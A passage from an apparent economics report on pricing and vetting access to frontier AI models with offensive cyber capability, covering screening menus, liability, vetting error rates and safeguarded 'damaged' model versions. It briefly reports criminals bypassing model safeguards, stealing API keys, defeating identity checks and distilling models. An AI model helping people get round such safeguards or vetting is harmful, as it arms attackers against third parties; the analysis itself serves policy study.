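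Real permission tiers can probably require more verification than this example suggests before buyers give up. A penetration tester whose requests the public model blocks gains a great deal from approval and would put up with a long form. The example describes someone for whom the public version is already quite good, such as a developer who occasionally runs into a refusal and may well decide not to apply.

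Competition between vetted programmes could lower prices further. Stole and Rochet study two sellers with the same marginal costs, whose products appeal to somewhat different buyers. If competition is intense enough, both sell efficient qualities and charge cost plus the same fee on every version. A firm that has passed both Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks can compare their offers freely. But each company runs its own check, so a firm that has passed only one must apply again before it can switch, which gives the seller that approved it first some protection from competition.

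### Charging by group

From a approved customer's application, Anthropic learns whether the customer is an individual, a testing firm, an in-house team or a government body, what work it does and, for many Red Team applicants, roughly how many people are on the team. If these facts are related to how much customers value access, Anthropic could offer each group its own menu, which economists call segmentation.

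In the running example, suppose the seller learns through verification whether a buyer's valuation is above or below 0.5. The menu for the upper group does not change, because the seller wasn't serving anyone in the lower group. For the lower group, the highest valuation is now 0.5, so virtual value rises from 2θ − 1 to 2θ − 0.5 and the seller serves buyers from θ = 0.25 upwards. The highest-quality version it offers them has quality 0.5 and a price of 0.1875. The upper group pays 0.3125 for the same version.

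Nobody loses from this split, and the seller's profit and buyers' total surplus both rise by 12.5%. But it works only if the upper group cannot buy from the lower group's menu. A buyer with θ = 0.6 gets a surplus of 0.01 from the upper menu but would get 0.1125 from the lower group's best version. If many such buyers could pose as members of the lower group, the seller would withdraw the discount.

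Only buyers in the lower group need to prove which group they belong to, as with a student discount. The proof also has to be easy to provide, since no member of that group gains more than 0.0625 from the discount. The hardware key and identity check that OpenAI requires of individuals might be a reasonable burden for someone who wants exploit analysis, but a large one for someone who only wants a lower price.

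The gains depend on where the dividing line falls. If verification separates buyers above and below 0.8, the seller's profit rises by 30%, but buyers as a whole lose 14% of their surplus. Buyers below the line get better versions, while those above it each pay 0.09 more for the same versions as before. In this example, buyers as a group lose from any dividing line between about 0.69 and 1.

In *Screening and Segmenting*, Bergemann and colleagues find that the division of the market that is best for buyers keeps some of the highest-valuation buyers in every segment. Grouping low-valuation buyers in one segment gives the seller a reason to serve them well, which raises the rents of any high-valuation buyers in that segment. But high-valuation buyers in a segment of their own would lose those rents. Applying the paper's method to the running example raises buyers' surplus by a third and the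 seller's profit by 11%.

A developer has no reason to choose that division, because it would prefer to learn each customer's valuation as precisely as possible. Verification data also tend to sort customers by size and sector, which separates those with high valuations from the rest instead of mixing them.

In some markets, no way of dividing buyers into groups helps them overall. When demand is regular and quality q costs q²/2, Bergemann and colleagues' condition for this is that the inverse hazard rate at the lowest valuation must be at most half that valuation. If valuations are uniformly distributed with a maximum of 1, the lowest must be at least 2/3. Firms that apply for Red Team Access may be such a market, since they presumably all value the tier highly. If so, pricing by group within that tier would harm them overall.

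There is no public evidence that either company uses verification data to set prices. Anthropic's guide for applicants does not link prices to their answers, and OpenAI lists one price for GPT-6 Cyber. The credits OpenAI offers defenders come closest to a group discount. Negotiated contracts could include other discounts that are not public. For example, Anthropic's customers with committed contracts get Mythos on cloud platforms through a private offer, which could carry individual terms.

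The companies also have a good reason to keep pricing separate from vetting. If applicants expected to pay more for having a large team or a valuable project, they would be tempted to understate the team's size or the project's value, and reviewers would know less about who was using the model and for what.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the main know-your-customer (KYC) proposal for AI concerned cloud computing, not access to models. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed duties for companies that rent out computing infrastructure and their foreign resellers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and President Biden's later order on AI. According to the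 National Law Review, providers would have to run written customer identification programmes similar to those at banks and report foreigners who trained large models that could assist in cyberattacks.

Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) explains that the proposed rule covered services on which customers can run software they choose. Customers who send questions to Claude or GPT don't run their own software on the service, so the rule would probably have missed most buyers of model access. It would have applied when someone rented machines to train or run a model, including an open-weight one.

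The department seems to have let the proposal lapse without formally withdrawing it. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which summarises a copy of the document collected in March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

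Later rules require those who supply or operate chips to check their customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* reports that know-your-customer (KYC) checks became a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips at about that time. VOVE ID has a commercial interest in KYC rules, so its account is weaker evidence than the text of a rule.

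A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including any ownership or control from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in those places or have parent companies there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

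The threshold caps how much computing a data centre can rent to a Chinese company without this licence. If the location of a company's headquarters were unrelated to how much it values computing, the earlier result on caps would apply, and cloud companies would have no reason to change their prices for everyone else. The rule also covers indirect access, so a cloud company might want to know whom its largest tenants serve and could question an AI developer about its customers.

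The same rule removed an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The government had never enforced the classification. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Trump administration considered licensing the most powerful models before it issued a lighter executive order on 2 June 2026. Neither that order nor the November rule created a general duty for developers to identify customers before selling them access to a model. The checks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's permission tiers are the companies' own policy, unlike the export controls of June 2026.

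## Why buyers of dangerous capability are not just high-valuation buyers

In screening theory, the buyers who want the best version most are the seller's best customers. In a market for AI models, some of these buyers may be dangerous, meaning their use of the model is expected to harm people outside the sale. Pricing is a poor way to keep them out, because willingness to pay for a capability doesn't show how a buyer would use it. If the seller bears part of the harm, limiting who may buy can lead it to offer a better top version, even when computing capacity is plentiful. The formulas and numerical results below are derived here unless credited to a paper.

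### Criminals and defenders can value the same version equally

A penetration tester and an intruder may ask a model for the same exploit against the same server. Only the tester has the owner's consent, but the seller cannot tell this from the request or the price each would pay. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that expanding access requires more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

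Suppose honest buyers' valuations for a version that writes exploits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If criminals' valuations follow the same distribution, a price of 0.5 turns away half of each group, so criminals make up the same share of customers as they would if access were free. If no criminal valued the version at more than 0.5, that price would keep all of them out. But if criminals' valuations were spread evenly between 0 and 2, it would turn away half the honest buyers and only a quarter of the criminals, so criminals would make up a larger share of customers.

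Dangerous buyers also want particular capabilities more than general quality. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Blocking those tasks would remove much of the model's value to these customers and hardly affect someone writing a sales report, whereas lowering the model's general quality would hurt both.

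Even among known attackers, technical skill was a weak sign of danger. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score and found that skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score. The correlation for the number of attack techniques an account used was similar, at 0.27. Accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network scored highest, so what customers asked for was more informative than how expert they seemed. But a seller sees those requests only after customers have started using the model. The study also covers only malicious accounts, so it can't show how well the same signals would separate attackers from honest customers.

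Professional credentials can mislead too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group in which two operators were undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. Another attacker, a suspected affiliate of the data-theft collective ShinyHunters, claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. People like these might well have credentials that help a testing firm qualify for Red Team Access.

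### What attackers pay

Many attackers are reluctant to pay for AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forum discussions, found many requests for free access to supposedly criminal chatbots. Users who hit usage limits on mainstream models looked for cheap premium accounts, and there was a lively trade in resold accounts.

Groups with suspected state links also try to avoid paying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that one China-linked group tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts to share the cost.

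A higher price deters only attackers who would otherwise pay it, and some steal access instead. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. It notes that a stolen key can be resold, provides computing at someone else's expense, and makes the attack appear to come from the key's owner. Raising the price of the top tier would make its keys more valuable to thieves. A limit on spending per key would probably do more to stop them.

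Some attackers try hard to get the newest model. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a pre-release version of Claude, all of which failed. The same group had demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million over data from an earlier victim, so it could presumably have paid for a subscription.

Dangerous buyers therefore seem to vary in valuation much as honest ones do. The evidence doesn't show which group would pay more on average, because forum posts overrepresent people who ask for things in public and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable.

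Friction may deter less determined people. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found that forum users had increasing difficulty bypassing the safeguards on mainstream models after late 2024, and most bypasses stopped working within about a week. Many users turned to open-weight models that were slower and less useful. The study found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, though successful attackers have little reason to advertise. By May 2026, Google had found criminals with a previously unknown exploit that it believes they developed with AI.

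### Adding harm and liability to the menu

Suppose that, in the running example, a share π of buyers is dangerous at every valuation, and that a dangerous buyer with a version of quality q causes harm of hq²/2. The seller bears a fraction ℓ of that harm through lawsuits, fines, lost business or new restrictions. Its expected cost per customer is then

q²/2 + ℓπhq²/2.

The marginal cost of quality rises from q to (1 + ℓπh)q. The seller sets this equal to virtual value, φ(θ), so

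q(θ) = φ(θ)/(1 + ℓπh).

If ℓπh equals 1, the seller halves the quality and price of every version, so the top version's quality falls from 1 to 0.5. If vetting then cuts the dangerous share by 80%, ℓπh falls to 0.2 and the top version's quality rises to 0.83.

| Dangerous buyers | ℓπh | Version for θ = 0.7 | Top version | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or no liability | 0 | 0.4 at 0.24 | 1 at 0.75 | 0.083 |
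| Evenly spread, no vetting | 1 | 0.2 at 0.12 | 0.5 at 0.375 | 0.042 |
| The same, after vetting removes 80% of them | 0.2 | 0.33 at 0.20 | 0.83 at 0.625 | 0.069 |
| Half as many, evenly spread | 0.5 | 0.27 at 0.16 | 0.67 at 0.50 | 0.056 |
| Half as many, concentrated among keen buyers | From 0 at θ = 0.5 to 1 at θ = 1 | 0.29 at 0.17 | 0.5 at 0.35 | 0.048 |

When dangerous buyers are rare, this matters only if each one causes very large harm. If they are one in a thousand and the seller bears all the harm, ℓπh equals 1 only if h is 1,000. A dangerous buyer of a version with quality 1 would then cause harm of 500, more than 600 times what that version costs when there is no liability.

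Vetting improves this menu because it changes the mix of buyers, whereas barring a random half of buyers left the basic menu unchanged. Honest buyers who pass vetting also benefit. At θ = 1, their surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.208, before any cost of applying.

The table assumes that vetting is free and turns away no honest buyers. If vetting turns some away at random, the seller in this example still gains as long as it keeps more than 60% of its honest customers. A seller that bore only a tenth of the harm, with ℓπh at 0.1 before vetting and 0.02 after, would gain only if it lost less than about 7% of its honest customers.

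If liability ℓ is close to zero, the seller offers nearly the full menu to everyone and has almost no financial reason to vet buyers. A legal limit on who may buy would then reduce harm without improving any version, and its only effect on the seller would be lost sales. With no liability, the market is worth a total of 0.125 per potential buyer to buyers and the seller, and harm to others exceeds that once πh is above 1.5.

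It is unclear how much of the harm AI developers would have to pay for. After Google reported misuse of its models in February 2026, a commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said the company might be liable for damage done by attackers, but that who would pay was an open question. One such comment is thin evidence about the law. But ℓ also includes costs that no court imposes, such as the sales Anthropic lost when export controls led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For a catastrophe, ℓ is probably low, because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

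h is not constant either. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. If the rest reflects more capable models, a seller would need stricter vetting to keep ℓπh from rising.

### When danger rises with valuation

The last two rows of the table have the same average ℓπh among the buyers served. When dangerous buyers are concentrated at high valuations, the top version has quality 0.5 instead of 0.67, while the version for θ = 0.7 is slightly better. The seller offers a narrower range of quality because the most dangerous customers now buy its best version.

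The effect is larger when dangerous buyers are more concentrated at high valuations. Suppose all of them have valuations above 0.9, and ℓπh is 3 in this group. The seller can't give these buyers a worse version than it gives buyers with slightly lower valuations, so it bunches everyone with a valuation above about 0.68 into a single version of quality 0.35. Most buyers of that version are honest customers with valuations below 0.9, who get a worse version because the seller can't tell them apart from the dangerous buyers. If vetting removed the dangerous buyers, the seller could offer the full menu again.

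When danger is concentrated among buyers with low valuations, a high price excludes some of the people vetting would otherwise have to exclude. Poorly funded criminals who wouldn't pay for a top tier do not make that tier riskier to sell, unless they steal access to it.

### When one sale is enough

The formula assumes that a weak version does little harm, so degrading the menu is a useful response. Recent evidence casts doubt on this. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the misuse that Anthropic chose to report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, of distillation, involved Fable or the Mythos class. Fable went on sale only in June, so this is weak evidence of how attractive it would be without safeguards. But the weaker models were enough for serious attacks. The lone hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte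 of data from one technology provider.

If dangerous buyers do the same harm with any version, liability leads the seller to drop versions from the bottom of the menu instead of the top. Suppose each customer adds 0.02 to the seller's expected liability, whichever version they buy. Buyers with valuations between 0.5 and 0.6 no longer bring in enough to cover that liability, so the seller drops the versions it sold them. The other versions keep their quality but cost 0.01 more. Anthropic and OpenAI still sell cheap models to anyone who pays, which suggests they expect to pay little for the harm those models do.

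A capability might also become dangerous only above some threshold, such as the quality at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and each customer with a better version adds 0.1 to expected liability. Even the buyer with the highest valuation brings in only 0.08 more with a version above the threshold than with one at 0.6, so the seller stops there. If vetting cuts the added liability to 0.02, the seller can offer better versions to vetted buyers with valuations of at least 0.9. It sells nothing between 0.6 and 0.8, because the extra revenue from those versions wouldn't cover the liability. This menu would look much like current ones, with a public model kept below a threshold and a permission tier well above it.

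Raising the price or selling to fewer customers doesn't give much protection if one sale can do most of the damage. With a single working exploit, one customer can harm everyone who runs the same software. Google found an exploit that criminals had planned to use on a large scale. It bypassed two-factor login on a popular system administration tool, though only for an attacker who already had a valid password. Google Threat Intelligence Group worked with the tool's vendor on the flaw and thinks its intervention may have prevented the attack.

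A customer can also pass the capability on to others by distilling the model into a copy. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reports that Google has seen more attempts to copy its models through legitimate routes such as APIs. The harm from such a customer includes any harm that users of the copy later cause.

### How much a vetting check can achieve

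Suppose 10,000 people apply for a permission tier and 10 of them are malicious. The check passes 95% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones.

| | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Approved | About 9,490 | 1 | About 0.01% |
| Refused | About 500 | 9 | About 1.8% |

The check makes the approved group nearly ten times safer. If ℓπh were 1 before the check, it would be about 0.1 afterwards, and the top version would recover from 0.5 to about 0.9. But the check also refuses about 55 honest applicants for every malicious one it stops, so it is worthwhile only if stopping one malicious applicant prevents more harm than refusing 55 honest ones causes. That is probably true for a capability that could shut down a hospital's computers, but it might not be for a slightly better code scanner.

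If one sale is enough for great harm, the thing to measure is the chance that at least one malicious applicant gets through, not the malicious share of buyers. With 10 malicious applicants, each having a 10% chance of passing the check, that chance is 65%. To bring it below 5%, the check would have to pass no more than about one malicious applicant in 200.

A second check could help only if it catches people the first one missed. Two independent checks with these error rates would leave a 10% chance of approving at least one malicious applicant and would refuse about 970 honest ones. In practice, both checks may make the same mistakes, such as approving someone with a convincing stolen identity or refusing a small firm without the usual documents.

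The result also depends on who applies. A permission tier may attract malicious people because it offers what the public version refuses. If 100 of the 10,000 applicants are malicious, the same check approves 10 of them. The approved group is then as dangerous as the applicants in the first example. But some malicious people will not apply because they would have to identify themselves.

According to Anthropic, the group that sought the pre-release model used automated tools to get through identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces. It also sent victims to imitation verification pages that relayed their details to the real service, then captured the verified session when they completed the check. An AI developer that relies on a photo ID and a selfie could face similar methods.

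Theft after approval may matter more than mistakes in screening applicants. If thieves steal working credentials from 0.1% of the honest approved customers, nine or ten intruders gain access, compared with the one malicious applicant who passed. This would cancel almost all the benefit of the check. Rules on login security and replacing keys are therefore as important as background checks, even though they don't help the seller judge a customer's intentions.

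### Selling something that other buyers fear

Economists have studied sales that harm people other than the buyer. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Russia and the United States had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would acquire nuclear material or weapons. Ukraine agreed to give up its arsenal and received large payments from both countries. In 1994 alone, the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons.

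In the paper's model, a seller has one indivisible object. Each buyer has a value for it and suffers a loss if certain other buyers get it. Buyers can't avoid that loss by staying out of the market, so the seller can charge them for protection. If a buyer refuses to pay, the seller threatens to give the object to whichever other buyer would harm them most.

For example, suppose buyer A would pay 10 for the object, but B would lose 8 and C would lose 6 if A owned it. B and C have no use for it themselves. The seller could get 10 by selling to A, but it gets 14 by keeping the object and collecting 8 from B and 6 from C, who would pay that much to keep A from getting it. When the seller knows every value and loss, it earns the most by selling only if some buyer's value exceeds the total harm that buyer would cause. Otherwise it keeps the object and still collects payments.

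The result changes when each buyer's value and harmfulness are private. Jehiel and colleagues prove that, in this case, a buyer's chance of getting the object can't depend on how much harm that buyer would do. The harm falls on others, so it doesn't affect what the buyer is willing to pay. If the seller gave better terms to buyers who claimed to be harmless, every buyer would say so. The seller can therefore consider only the harm it expects from a buyer with a given value.

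In the paper's numerical example, two buyers have values and harms that are each uniform between 0 and 1. The seller sells only if the higher value is above 3/4, compared with 1/2 without the harms. A buyer whose value is too low to get the object still pays 3/8 to make a sale to the other buyer less likely. The seller's expected revenue is about 1.11, compared with about 0.42 without the harms. Selling to the buyer with the higher value can still do more harm than good, because the seller does not know how harmful that buyer is.

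By the same proof, no menu of prices and versions can make buyers of AI models reveal how dangerous they are. A developer needs evidence beyond the buyer's word, such as identity documents, references or records of use. The paper also subtracts expected harm from virtual value, which is similar to the liability model above. If harmfulness rises with value, the seller subtracts more for buyers with higher values, much as it lowered the top of the menu when danger was concentrated among keen customers.

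The paper's treatment of payments is harder to apply to AI. In the paper, everyone whom a sale would harm is also a potential buyer, and the seller can charge each of them, so it has a financial reason to consider harm even without liability. Most victims of a cyberattack are not the AI developer's customers and can't pay the developer to refuse a sale, which is why the model for AI needs a liability term, ℓ.

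The paper also assumes that the seller can keep its promises. Ukraine could destroy its missiles to prove that it would not sell them later. A developer can sell access to any number of customers and change its policy next month, so its promise to exclude someone is less credible. But one implication of the paper may still hold, which is that security firms will pay more for a powerful model if they expect attackers to get it. The developer could then profit from fear of its own product, which gives its customers some reason to want someone else to do the vetting.

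### Should defenders get access first?

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI to favour people who defend computer systems. It recommends promoting wide use of low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and limiting the most dangerous to a few defenders.

Part of the argument is that attackers would still have tools if providers refused everyone. They may use open-weight models just behind the frontier or steal better ones, and some governments can develop their own. If law-abiding defenders have nothing comparable, attackers gain an advantage that *Asymmetry by Design* calls an "offensive overhang".

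A defender's purchase can also benefit people outside the sale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first partners, about 50 organisations, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more. It estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. In the liability model, such a customer has a negative h. Defenders can't charge everyone they protect, so they may buy less access than would be best for society. That is a reason to subsidise them, as Anthropic does with a $35 million credit fund for open-source security.

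The strongest practical objection is that finding flaws doesn't fix them. Anthropic itself says that checking, reporting and patching are now the bottleneck. The figure of 10,000 shows that the partners used their head start, but it doesn't measure how many flaws they fixed before an attacker could find them. A list of unpatched flaws is also dangerous if someone steals it.

The head start may also be short. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, far more than the roughly 200 in the project. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that managed access is complicated and may limit adoption. Its example excludes small businesses. Many organisations that criminals attack, such as schools and hospitals, lack the staff to use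 these tools even if they qualify.

Approving a defender for access can also make it a target. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Each added partner means more defensive work gets done, but it also gives attackers another set of credentials to steal.

These objections weigh most heavily against giving early access to organisations that only use software, and less against giving it to the people who write and maintain software, since one patch can protect a small hospital that never applied for access. *Asymmetry by Design* similarly recommends favouring software suppliers and others whose security work benefits third parties. This policy still depends on users installing the patches, which early access to a model does little to speed up.

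There is also disagreement about who should choose the defenders. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators or independent bodies to administer access tiers, because developers can assign tiers quickly but without outside verification. A regulator would have less reason to favour large customers, but it would still be prone to the same vetting errors and could be slower to approve a company already under attack.

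Developers can avoid part of the problem by selling the results of a model's work instead of direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code in a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit. This lowers h, the harm per dangerous buyer, instead of π. In the running example, cutting h by 80% would raise the top version from 0.5 to 0.83, just as vetting did, without turning anyone away. The actual reduction is probably smaller for open-source software, because an attacker who could submit someone else's code for scanning would still learn where its flaws were.

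## Safeguarded models as degraded versions of the top tier

Safeguards make the public version of a frontier model worse for customers such as penetration testers, and they don't make it noticeably cheaper to run. Sellers in other markets damage products on purpose so that they can charge more for the undamaged ones. Anthropic probably doesn't add safeguards for this reason, because it charges the same for its top model with and without them. It could still profit from limiting who can buy the version without safeguards if the companies it turns away compete with its own products. The numerical examples below are original to this report unless credited to a paper.

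### Why sellers damage their own products

In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that was half as fast as its existing one. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), *PC Magazine* found that the two were identical except for a few extra chips that IBM had put in the cheaper printer to slow it down. Hahn writes in *Damaged Durable Goods* (2002) that the slower printer clearly cost more to make.

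In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) explain such products as price discrimination. IBM wanted to reach people who wouldn't pay the full price, but a discounted printer that was just as fast would have attracted its existing customers too. Slowing down the cheaper printer kept those customers buying the expensive one.

The seller in Mussa and Rosen's model also makes its lower versions worse than is efficient, but those versions cost less to produce. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if both versions cost the same and every buyer values the damaged one at the same fraction of the full one, offering the damaged version never raises the seller's profit. Because the extra quality costs nothing, the seller does best by selling the full version to every buyer it serves.

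Damage can pay if it hurts keen buyers much more than others. Suppose a buyer would pay v for the full version and λ(v) for the damaged one, and either costs c to supply. McAfee's test is whether the ratio

(λ(v) − c)/(v − c)

falls as v rises, near the price the seller would charge if it sold only the full version. If it does, adding the damaged version raises profit. If the ratio rises with v throughout, adding it doesn't pay. Under a standard condition on demand, the answer doesn't depend on how many buyers there are at each valuation. The most profitable kind of damage removes everything that keen buyers would pay extra for and leaves the basic functions intact.

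Safeguards on an AI model could easily pass this test. Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 potential customers are security testers, who would pay 10 for the full model and 4 for a safeguarded one. The other 60 are ordinary users, who would pay 3 for either because they never ask about exploits. Each customer costs 1 to serve.

| Offer | Testers pay | Ordinary users pay | Seller's profit | Surplus of each tester |
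|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model only | 10 | Don't buy | 360 | 0 |
| Both models, at different prices | 9 | 3 | 440 | 1 |
| Both models, at the same price, with the full one for testers only | 3 | 3 | 200 | 7 |

In the second row, the safeguarded model brings in the ordinary users. A tester could get a surplus of 1 by buying it, so the seller has to cut the price of the full model from 10 to 9. The seller and the testers gain, and the ordinary users are no worse off.

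Deneckere and McAfee found that a damaged good can leave everyone better off in this way. Hahn gives a condition for a market with two kinds of buyer. Let μ be the share of keen buyers, and suppose they value the damaged version at u₁ and the others value it at u₂. For a single period, Hahn's condition for the damaged version to be profitable becomes

u₂ − μu₁ > (1 − μ)c.

In the example, the left side is 1.4 and the right side is 0.6. If the condition holds and the seller would otherwise have sold only to the keen buyers, nobody loses.

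The result reverses if the seller would otherwise have sold the full model to everyone. With 20 testers and 80 ordinary users, a seller that offered only the full model would earn the most by selling it to everyone at 3. Adding a safeguarded version would let the seller raise the testers' price to 9, and each tester's surplus would fall from 7 to 1.

### How Anthropic turned Mythos into Fable

In June 2026, two months after the members of Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable was Mythos 5 with added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When they flagged one, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos.

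Customers differ widely around that average. At launch Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, so a biologist would have met the classifiers constantly and an accountant hardly ever. The cybersecurity classifiers covered offensive work in general, and Fable made no progress on offensive tasks when Anthropic tested it with flagged requests blocked outright. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. For a seller that wanted to charge security testers more, these restrictions would be close to McAfee's most profitable kind of damage, since they remove what testers value most and leave other customers almost unaffected.

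Anthropic can also lift the safeguards one subject at a time. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while the company planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. The biologists' version is better than the public one for designing a gene therapy but not for testing a bank's network, so nobody could rank it against the Glasswing version on a single scale of quality.

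The latest versions work in much the same way. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic now sells the newer Opus 5.5. Mythos's score on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests rose from 61.7% in version 5.1 to 76.3% in version 5.2. Fable is therefore falling further behind Mythos for customers whose requests the classifiers flag.

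Whether Fable counts as a damaged good depends on which costs one includes. Fable is the same model as Mythos with classifiers added, so it probably costs at least as much to serve, except for the few requests that Opus handles. But selling Mythos to an unvetted customer adds to Anthropic's expected liability. If that added liability exceeds the cost of the classifiers, Fable is the cheaper version to sell, and Anthropic would have a reason to make it even if it could never charge more for Mythos.

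### What equal prices imply

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price, which it described as less than half that of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview must therefore have cost more than $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1 kept the June price in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Both 5.2 models are a fifth cheaper, and a faster service for either costs $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens.

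| Public model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Restricted model | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Mythos Preview | Over $20 and $100 |
| Fable 5 | $10 and $50 | Mythos 5 | $10 and $50 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | Mythos 5.2 | $8 and $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | GPT-6 Cyber | $20 and $100 |

The theory of damaged goods predicts that a seller who adds a damaged version has to cut the price of the full one. Anthropic's restricted model did become much cheaper when Fable arrived, though lower running costs could also explain the cut. The theory also predicts that the full version will still cost more, but Anthropic charges the same for both. In the example, charging everyone 3 cuts the seller's profit from 440 to 200.

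Vetting, not price, separates Fable's customers from Mythos's, so the two models are not steps on a Mussa–Rosen menu, although Fable may still be a step above Anthropic's cheaper models. If an upstream limit, such as a law, barred every security tester from buying, a seller of damaged goods would have no one left to steer away from its cheaper version and no reason to keep damaging it. Anthropic would still face dangerous buyers and would presumably keep Fable's safeguards. In the summer of 2026 it made them stricter after the US government restricted sales of Mythos, but this is weak evidence because someone had also found a way around the old safeguards.

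Bypasses also have different consequences for the two kinds of seller. McAfee describes a cheap Sharp DVD player whose remote control had one button hidden under the plastic. Owners discovered that cutting a hole in the plastic gave them the features of a more expensive player, so Sharp stood to lose the difference in price. A customer who gets around Fable's safeguards pays Anthropic the same price as a Mythos customer, so the company's heavy spending on preventing bypasses doesn't protect a price premium.

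Equal prices would be stronger evidence if security testers were a large part of the market. With one tester and 99 ordinary users, charging different prices would raise profit only from 200 to 206, and a seller might not bother. Anthropic could also earn money from approved customers through its plan requirements for the higher permission tiers, which could help it sell Enterprise seats. But a firm that uses the API can qualify without buying seats, so this is a poor way to collect a premium.

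OpenAI lets approved customers turn on reduced refusals for individual requests to its general models, without changing which model answers. This resembles the split between Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak mentions no extra charge for reduced refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, costs two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Paying that premium doesn't guarantee approval, but the premium may sort the customers who are approved. An organisation approved for both models can choose between GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals and the more expensive GPT-6 Cyber. This choice is a small Mussa–Rosen menu inside a permission tier. OpenAI built Astra first and then paid for further training, so the public Astra is not a damaged version of GPT-6 Cyber in the way that IBM's slow printer was a damaged version of its fast one. OpenAI may have set the higher price to recover the cost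 of that training from a small number of customers, to charge more to those who value the model most, or both.

### Restricting access to weaken rivals

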